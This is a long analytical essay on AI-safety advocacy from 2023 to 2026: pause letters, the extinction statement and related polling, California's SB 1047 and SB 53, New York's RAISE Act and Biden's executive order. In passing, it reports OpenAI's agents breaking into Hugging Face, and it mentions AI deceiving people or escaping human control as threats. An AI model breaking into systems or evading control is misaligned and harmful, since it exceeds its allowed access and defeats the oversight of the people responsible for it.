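The Future of Life Institute dropped the fixed period in its next major appeal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated September 2025, called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 134,000 people have signed. These conditions address the question of what happens after six months, but the ban is a much larger demand than the pause.

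In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies published a more cautious appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the wording because people could sign without endorsing an immediate intervention or a particular view of the danger. He also noted that "pacing" had replaced "pause".

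Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most direct verdict on the 2023 letter of any head of a leading laboratory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter and wrote that pausing or slowing "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

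The models' limits were obvious in 2023, and participants in that year's debate had made the same argument about timing as Amodei, so his judgment of the letter did not rest only on hindsight. But he had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic was one of the few companies that a pause would have affected.

His argument is also stronger against the halt, which may have been proposed too early, than against the rest of the letter. The organisers had wanted governments to use the time to build regulators, audits and ways of tracking computing power. More than three years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace. Amodei himself proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and the organisers had already asked for independent audits in 2023.

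The events of 2026 do not vindicate the halt itself, because a six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, nearly three years before the developments that changed Amodei's mind. They also do not show that the letter persuaded him, since he attributed his change of mind to recent events and called the earlier idea a poor one.

Other company heads agreed with Amodei within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction. OpenAI had by then interrupted training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, which also noted that Musk had signed the 2023 letter. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by a national news outlet less than four years after the letter, wrongly said that Musk, its most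 famous signatory, had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) quoted Musk as saying he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time".

Company heads were still discussing the idea in December 2026, when Amodei published a second essay that proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

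### Whether politicians attacked it on party lines

In the spring of 2023, Republicans disagreed about the letter. Representative Brian Mast of Florida told Fox News that Musk was "rightfully being cautious" and that he agreed with putting the brakes on. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a leader of the Senate's AI caucus, opposed a pause because he doubted that anyone could enforce it on America's rivals. But he called the signatories "really bright people" in Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, and said he would like to hear what they hoped to accomplish in six months. Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’* described lawmakers of both parties as finding common ground on oversight while the White House stayed relatively quiet.

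These Republicans did not treat the letter as a Democratic cause, though a few interviews cannot rule out partisan attacks elsewhere. Musk's signature probably made the letter harder to see that way, especially after he backed Trump in the 2024 election.

By September 2026 the most powerful Republicans opposed a slowdown. Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium, according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Trump also called the case for slowing down "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they had been seeking rules to protect themselves from competition, or staging "an election-season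 psyop". But Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, was campaigning for a compulsory pause.

That is closer to a party divide than anything in the 2023 reactions, but it is doubtful that the letter caused it. Trump, Johnson and Sacks were attacking the company heads' new proposals, and in the reports none of them mentions the letter. Johnson's main reason was competition with China, which Rounds had also cited in 2023, when he was still complimenting the signers. The letter also did not stop all Republicans from working with its publisher, the Future of Life Institute. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companion apps.

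## The extinction-risk statement and the criticism it drew

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". They did not call for any specific action.

The Center for AI Safety gave two reasons for publishing the statement. First, people who worried about the worst dangers found it hard to say so, even though everyone was talking about AI, and a short statement might make that easier. Second, the center hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who fears looking foolish has less reason to stay quiet after famous colleagues have signed in public.

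Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, headed the list of signatories. Next came three heads of leading AI companies, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, none of whom had signed the pause letter. The signatories also included professors at leading Chinese institutions, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Bill Gates. The only serving member of Congress among the leading names was Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and his signature is weak evidence that the statement belonged to one party.

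### Why it is hard to call a failure

The extinction-risk statement's signatories made a claim about what governments should care about and set no deadline, so no event can prove that the statement succeeded or failed. Governments could ignore the subject for ten years without proving the signatories wrong. The call for a pause could be tested, because anyone could check in September 2023 whether the laboratories had paused.

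A reviewer can still judge the statement against its two stated purposes. On publicity, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who think extinction is the wrong thing to campaign on, rated it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* as the most successful effort so far at capturing public and media attention. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in the week it came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered a California teenager's suicide and the lawsuit that followed. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and a limited guide to what the public cares about. People can also come to favour regulation without searching for it.

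The second purpose was to show that many experts shared the concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers a survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, about 3% concerned existential risk. More researchers worried about controlling future advanced AI, and many more about how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. Researchers who gave these other answers could still have signed the statement, since they could consider extinction risk a global priority without it being their greatest worry. But the survey is a good reason not to treat the signatories as a representative sample of their field.

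### The objections and the replies

Some critics thought that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and disinformation. The signatories had used the word "alongside" to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with its present harms. Political scientists at the University of Zurich later tested whether such talk was a distraction in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present problems.

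The Zurich experiments are a good reply to the fear that ordinary readers would stop caring about discrimination, but a weaker one to concerns about lawmakers, journalists and donors, whose time and money are limited. The experiments did not study committees, and a Senate committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on hiring software.

Another complaint was that the signatories never explained how AI would kill everyone. They left this out on purpose, so that someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus and someone who fears that AI will escape human control could sign the same sentence. But an official who accepts the statement still doesn't know what to do next, because the first danger calls for controls on biological knowledge and laboratory supplies, and the second calls for research on controlling AI or limits on building it.

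The most damaging objection was the suspicion that company heads were warning about their own products to get rules that suited them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by making it harder for competitors to enter. The suspicion was reasonable. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a new one can. Critics also suspected that calling a product a threat to humanity made it sound powerful to investors.

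But the statement contains no rule that could favour anyone, and many signatories, McKibben among them, had no AI company to protect. A better test of the company heads' motives is how they behaved when lawmakers proposed binding rules, as California's did the following year.

### Why members of the public disagreed

Elsey and Moss (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, polled 2,503 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of the statement, and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new group of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers, and sorted by theme the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count under several themes or none.

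| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) does not include company motives in its list of reasons. So in 2023, suspicion about those motives seems to have mattered more to commentators than to members of the public who rejected the statement.

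Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Others thought climate change was more urgent, and younger people were much more likely than older ones to put another priority first (43.3% against 27.8%). People with these objections might still support strict rules for AI. Rethink Priorities therefore suggested that the comparison might provoke a backlash, but said it could not tell from the answers whether the comparison had made anyone less worried about AI. The sample was not representative of the country, and people don't always know their real reasons for an opinion.

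### Whether extinction was the wrong message

By late 2025, some people who shared the signatories' fears were arguing that extinction was a poor subject for a public campaign. Two experiments partly support this view.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Because people had to choose, they couldn't rate every message highly.

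Messages about jobs scored best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, another catastrophic risk, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters.

The scores are relative, and zero means that people picked a message as best about as often as they picked it as worst, so even the bottom theme might move many people if they saw it alone. Nobody in the test signed or wrote anything. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the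 public on AI, and had an interest in finding a message that works.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a stronger, preregistered test by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On the group's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

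The index ranks harms against one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that the message had a seventh of the effect on signatures. The entrepreneur gives only the petition's total, not the signatures for each harm, so the size of the effect on behaviour remains unclear. The Lab had warned in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign.

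The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), however, reports that the Lab's research found people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, not the environment. Both accounts can be right if the harm that worries people most is not the one that gets them to act. In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and it is easier to feel angry at a company building a data centre nearby than at a future machine.

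The entrepreneur also compares the turnout at a London protest in February 2026, the largest that PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction, had ever held, with support for a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people joined the protest, while the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison favours the petition, because signing takes less effort than marching. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at a San Francisco protest that March at no more than a couple of hundred, so the London turnout was not unusually low.

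### What the polls add

The September 2026 Politico poll appears to contradict the experiments. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, and 63% said AI could destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), that figure combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly do so, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. The combined figure was 61% among people who voted for the right in 2024 and 72% among those who voted for the left. The gap was slightly wider on pausing AI development, which 44% of the right and 58% of the left wanted.

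The timing probably raised these numbers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned on 8 September, warning publicly that AI could escape human control, as Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) recounts, and Amodei had called for a slowdown days before the poll. The wording also mattered. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters around the beginning of June whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked at the end of September about concern.

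| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, June 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% |
| Jain, June 2026 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

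Jain also found the best explanation for the apparent contradiction between the polls and the message experiments. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so a belief can be common without being a priority. Polls about danger measure what people believe, while the message experiments measured which harm makes people want to act.

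Almost one in four British adults told the pollster Opinium in September 2026 that they had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of warnings about the threat to humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. But using a chatbot less is a private decision that puts little pressure on politicians.

The experiments give a campaigner who wants crowds and petitions good reason to start with jobs or children. They are much weaker grounds for calling the 2023 statement a mistake, because its organisers were trying to get experts to speak openly, and the experiments did not test experts. The organisers also could not have consulted the experiments, which had not yet been run. Warnings about extinction can persuade a small, influential audience. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used them to persuade more than 100 British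 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public.

### Self-interest as a charge from right and left

Critics still suspected the companies' motives after the argument over the statement had ended. When company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, a columnist at the conservative site Townhall (2026) accused Musk of "anticompetitive regulatory capture" and compared the fear of AI to the Salem witch trials. David Sacks made a similar accusation that month.

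Bernie Sanders also attacked the motives of the people who run AI companies. Speaking at the same Washington event as Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, he said that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI, and that their chief goal was "even more wealth and more power". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported the speech with approval.

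The columnist and Sanders both think the owners are greedy, but they draw different conclusions. The columnist thinks greed explains the warnings, so Congress should ignore them. Sanders takes the danger seriously and thinks greed is the reason not to let the companies manage it themselves. Greed alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because a greedy person can exaggerate a danger or create one.

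Most of the public was closer to Sanders. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. 55% thought slowing AI development, as the company heads were asking, was good, and 13% thought it was bad.

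## The SB 1047 campaign and the search for who caused its defeat

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Musk's company xAI supported it, and so did Anthropic after lawmakers acted on its feedback, according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. These positions are evidence about whether large AI companies wanted rules to hold back smaller rivals, as some critics suspected.

Alexander went too far in thinking that the opposition of three of the biggest companies proved the critics "exactly wrong". The bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, so it gave large companies little protection from small ones. The large companies also had an ordinary reason to oppose it, since it would have cost them money.

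### What the bill required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, after attending "A.I. salons" in San Francisco where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology. One of the bill's three sponsors, a progressive nonprofit, contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics could use without asking investors for money.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold matched the one in Biden's order. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but could not have lowered the $100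 million minimum. Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the covered models were just beyond the best models of the time, such as GPT-4.

Lawmakers wanted to prevent "critical harm". They defined it as one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
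- the same scale of damage from an AI model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

Harm that someone did with information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harms. It would have had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets, and show the full text to the state's attorney general on request. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have barred it from releasing the model if an unreasonable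 risk of critical harm remained.

Other duties continued after release. From 2026 the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

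Under the bill, the attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order a company to comply. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Employees could ask a court for protection if their company punished them for telling the state about a danger. It gave people injured by an AI model no new right to sue, so they would have relied on existing law.

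### What the amendments removed

Wiener announced the last big set of amendments on 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Readers can compare the bill before and after the amendments using the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

| Provision | July 2024 | Final version |
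|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a state board | No division, but the board remained |
| Yearly statement on compliance | To the division, under penalty of perjury | To the attorney general, with no mention of perjury |
| When a developer could not release a model | Unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
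| Who could sue for the state | Attorney general or labor commissioner | Attorney general |
| First yearly audit | 2028 | 2026 |

Pluribus News reported that the amendments also limited fines on developers to cases of actual harm or a threat to public safety. Most of the changes made the bill milder, but the earlier date for audits made it stricter.

The amended bill also required "reasonable care", a standard that Kohler and Klaus, two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, considered familiar. Negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care that their products did not hurt people. Kohler and Klaus thought the bill mostly spelled out how to meet that duty. But it would also have given the state new powers to act, before any accident, against a company that refused to test its models.

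### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The final votes, in late August, were closer. Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9 in the Assembly, where 41 is the smallest possible majority. Members could add their votes later that day, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists seven more on each side, for a total of 48 to 16. The table combines these figures with Alexander's Senate count and the party breakdowns of two committee votes from Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Alexander's Assembly count was one vote off on each side, so his Senate count may be slightly off too.

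| Vote in 2024 | For | Against | Party detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Appropriations Committee, 16 May | 5 | 0 | Five Democrats in favour, and neither Republican voted |
| Assembly privacy committee, 18 June | 8 | 0 | Eight Democrats in favour, and none of the three Republicans voted |
| Full Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | At least six Democrats against |
| Full Senate, 29 August | 29 | 9 | Republicans held nine seats |

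Kohler and Klaus call SB 1047 a bipartisan bill, but the committee votes offer little evidence of that. Republicans on both committees did not vote on it, and the nine votes against it in the Senate would fit a party-line vote. In the Assembly, however, six of the seven members who added a late "no" were Democrats. One of them, Jacqui Irwin, had voted for the bill in committee in June, before Wiener softened it.

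### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of Wiener's argument. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected the objections that there was no problem to solve and that a state had no business regulating threats to national security. He thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

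Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, so the law could give people a false sense of security. The bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom also wanted the rules to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he worried about slowing innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

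He did not mention either party.

### Allies and opponents in both parties

Leading Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, although a Democrat had written it. Nancy Pelosi called it "ill informed", and Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna also opposed it, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which led the campaign against the bill, endorsed Trump in July 2024. Elon Musk, who supported the bill, also endorsed Trump that month.

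The public was not split by party either. After a dispute over a slanted poll, supporters and opponents of the bill agreed on neutral wording for another. Alexander reports that Californians in the new poll favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans.

Yet in retrospect, SB 1047 can easily look like a party conflict. A Democrat wrote it in a state that Democrats run, and few Republican legislators seem to have supported it. Alexander noted that some opponents in Silicon Valley were already calling it the work of "nanny-state Democrats", which is why he was so pleased to have Musk's endorsement. The bill also looked like a left-wing cause because more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it and the socialist magazine Jacobin described the fight as capitalism against humanity.

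Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who often fought with Trump, vetoed SB 1047, but later events probably strengthened the impression that Republicans had defeated it. In 2025 Trump's administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, and California became one of their main targets. Anyone who learned about the bill after that could easily make this mistake.

### Whether the drafting was to blame

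The day after the veto, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it failed because Wiener and his allies had attempted too much at once. The bill combined liability, audits, a regulator, whistleblower protection, public computing and identity checks for data centre customers. Ball considered the identity checks alone a major policy that hardly anyone had debated. He suggested splitting the bill and pursuing audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately.

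In Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, the disaster is the bill itself, not its defeat. Air Street, an investment firm, published the piece before the bill passed, so it is better evidence of what was wrong with an early draft than of why the bill failed. That draft covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If a company trained a model that large badly, much cheaper models might match it and fall under the law. Lawmakers removed that wording before the bill reached Newsom.

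The amendments make it harder to blame the drafting for the bill's defeat. Pelosi announced her opposition on 16 August, the day after Wiener announced he was dropping the perjury penalty and the new division. But Kohler and Klaus think the bill became controversial partly because its first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that alarmed open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. If so, the bill's reputation may have stayed damaged even after the wording changed.

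A year later Newsom signed a narrower law with two of the three parts Ball had suggested, transparency and whistleblower protection. This supports Ball's explanation, which would be wrong if Newsom would have vetoed a narrower bill too. Ball made his suggestion before Newsom signed that law, so it wasn't based on hindsight. But Newsom's own expert group had also backed the second bill, so its narrower scope may not be what persuaded him.

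### Whether misleading opposition was to blame

Transformer's writer blamed SB 1047's defeat on a dishonest campaign. The startup investor Y Combinator said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. Members of Congress said the bill would force companies to follow guidance that didn't exist.

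The bill's text shows that the first two claims were at best serious exaggerations by the time Newsom decided. Earlier versions did have a penalty for perjury, but perjury means lying under oath, and a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed it. In the final text, the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer still controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

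That is good evidence that opponents misled people, but weaker evidence that they caused the veto. Newsom mentioned neither claim in his veto message, and he rejected the broader argument that AI posed no danger worth regulating. The exaggerations could still have contributed indirectly by turning members of Congress against the bill and making a veto easier to defend. An account from Newsom's staff could settle this, for example by showing that he took the jail claim seriously or had decided before hearing it.

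Transformer's writer also pointed to lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a friend of Newsom's, and Google was a major donor to three of the Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. These connections show that opponents had access, but they don't show what opponents achieved with it.

### Whether the governor's own interests were to blame

Alexander blamed Newsom and his donors. He doubted that Andreessen Horowitz had the most influence, despite how vocal it was online. He suspected that Ron Conway did, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Conway and other opponents had spent decades building political connections, while organised AI safety advocacy was much younger. Transformer added that Newsom had presidential ambitions and couldn't risk alienating people like Conway.

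Alexander drew on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill and had an obvious reason to prefer a story in which they lost to money instead of to better arguments. He also admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. His main evidence was that Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill left out small developers, made no sense to him. Opponents had worried that the bill would reach small developers, and Alexander doubted that anyone sincerely held the view Newsom gave.

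That last claim is too strong. Many officials want to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Ball, who disliked this approach, gave several examples from Europe, the Biden administration and California. Newsom had already ordered companies seeking state contracts to document their uses of generative AI, so his objection to SB 1047 was consistent with his existing policy.

But Newsom's later conduct gives Alexander some support. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, also applied to the most advanced models and put its main duties on the largest companies. If he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out large models, he accepted the same feature a year later. He may have changed his mind after hearing from experts, or the real objection may have been to the earlier bill's cost. To test the donor theory, a reviewer would need to know what Conway and the others thought of SB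 53. If they fought it as hard as SB 1047 and Newsom signed it anyway, their influence probably didn't decide the 2024 veto.

All of these explanations depend on Newsom's decision, since the legislature had passed the bill. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill got 48. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years. Advocates therefore had to predict Newsom's decision to know whether SB 1047 would become law in the autumn of 2024.

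### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, with Li among its leaders, would advise him on frontier models. Alexander compared Newsom's search for a better law to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer, and expected little from the group, partly because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's company.

The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put these recommendations into law, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and the legislature passed it with votes from both parties. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. He presented it as a law that would help innovation as well as protect the public (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing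 California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and creates CalCompute. Wiener, who wrote both bills, left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits, identity checks at computing clusters and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The new bill was therefore milder, although some supporters of SB 1047 had warned after the veto that tech companies would regret it because people hostile to technology would write the next bill.

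New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Democratic assemblyman Alex Bores had introduced. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and signed it that December. Wiener later won a seat in Congress, while Bores lost his race for one.

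### Did the defeat prepare the later laws?

Some defenders of the campaign see the veto as a step towards these laws. The timing is consistent with that view, and in California the documents also support it. Newsom created the expert group when he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener turned the group's recommendations into SB 53. Newsom also credited SB 1047 with having "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI.

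But this doesn't show that the later laws depended on the bill's defeat. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stronger law a year sooner, and New York could have copied that one. The campaign deserves more credit for those laws than the veto does, because it forced the governor to take a position and offer an alternative.

California might have passed an AI law even without the SB 1047 campaign. Most leading developers had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models, and legislators could have turned those promises into law without SB 1047 as a model. When the state's Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto, it also said it expected policymakers to work on new AI standards in 2025 (CalChamber 2024). If a prominent opponent expected more rules, some law was probably coming anyway. It is less clear whether that law would have addressed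 catastrophic risk. Many of the AI bills Newsom signed in 2024 dealt with deepfakes, misinformation and other current problems, and without SB 1047 the legislature might have stayed with those.

### Did the campaign provoke the opposition?

Critics argue instead that the campaign frightened the industry into organising against all state regulation. The dates fit this too. Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 in the summer of 2024. The following March, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from a patchwork of state laws, and in May the House of Representatives passed the ten-year ban that the Senate later removed. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman helped launch the political fund Leading the Future.

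There is also some direct evidence that the bill helped persuade at least one group of investors that their side needed to organise. With the bill still before the legislature, Air Street's investors complained that safety advocates had built a network of think tanks while their opponents argued on social media. "One side has just not shown up to the fight," they wrote. They urged opponents to lobby in person and draft their own policies.

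The opposition had started before the bill. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced it, Ben Horowitz announced that his firm would donate to politicians according to their views on technology. In Europe, the French company Mistral had already lobbied hard over the EU's AI Act and won changes to its rules for open-source models. Air Street's investors called that campaign an example to follow.

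The industry also had other state laws to worry about. Colorado adopted a law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the legislature, and Trump singled out the Colorado law for criticism in his December 2025 order. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target because of the RAISE Act. By then, companies would have been fighting a bill in New York whatever had happened in California, even if, as a critic can argue, the RAISE Act grew out of SB 1047.

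Opponents may also have learned in 2024 that they could stop a popular bill even after it had passed both houses, which would have encouraged them to spend more the next time. If so, the veto did more than the campaign to build the later opposition, and advocates might have faced less of it if they had persuaded Newsom to sign. But they might also have faced more, since a law in force would have given companies a stronger reason to seek preemption. The dates aren't enough to tell which is right. A memo or interview in which one of Leading the Future's donors explained why they gave would be much better evidence.

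## Work with the Biden administration and the charge of taking sides

Advocates' work with the Biden administration left fewer public records than the letter, the statement or the California bill, so people disagree about what advocates did as well as whether they should have done it. Some of the evidence is in the text of Biden's Executive Order 14110. Much of the rest comes from journalists at Politico and from Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas who investigated the order's advisers in 2024.

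### What the order required

Biden based the order on eight principles, according to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Safety came first, followed by innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

Section 4 contained the provisions closest to the advocates' concerns. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Biden gave three examples of such threats: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

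A company building such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security measures, who possessed the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does), and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the department wrote its own definition, and models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

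These provisions required companies to disclose information but not to obtain a licence, so a company could tell the government that its model might help someone build a weapon and still release it.

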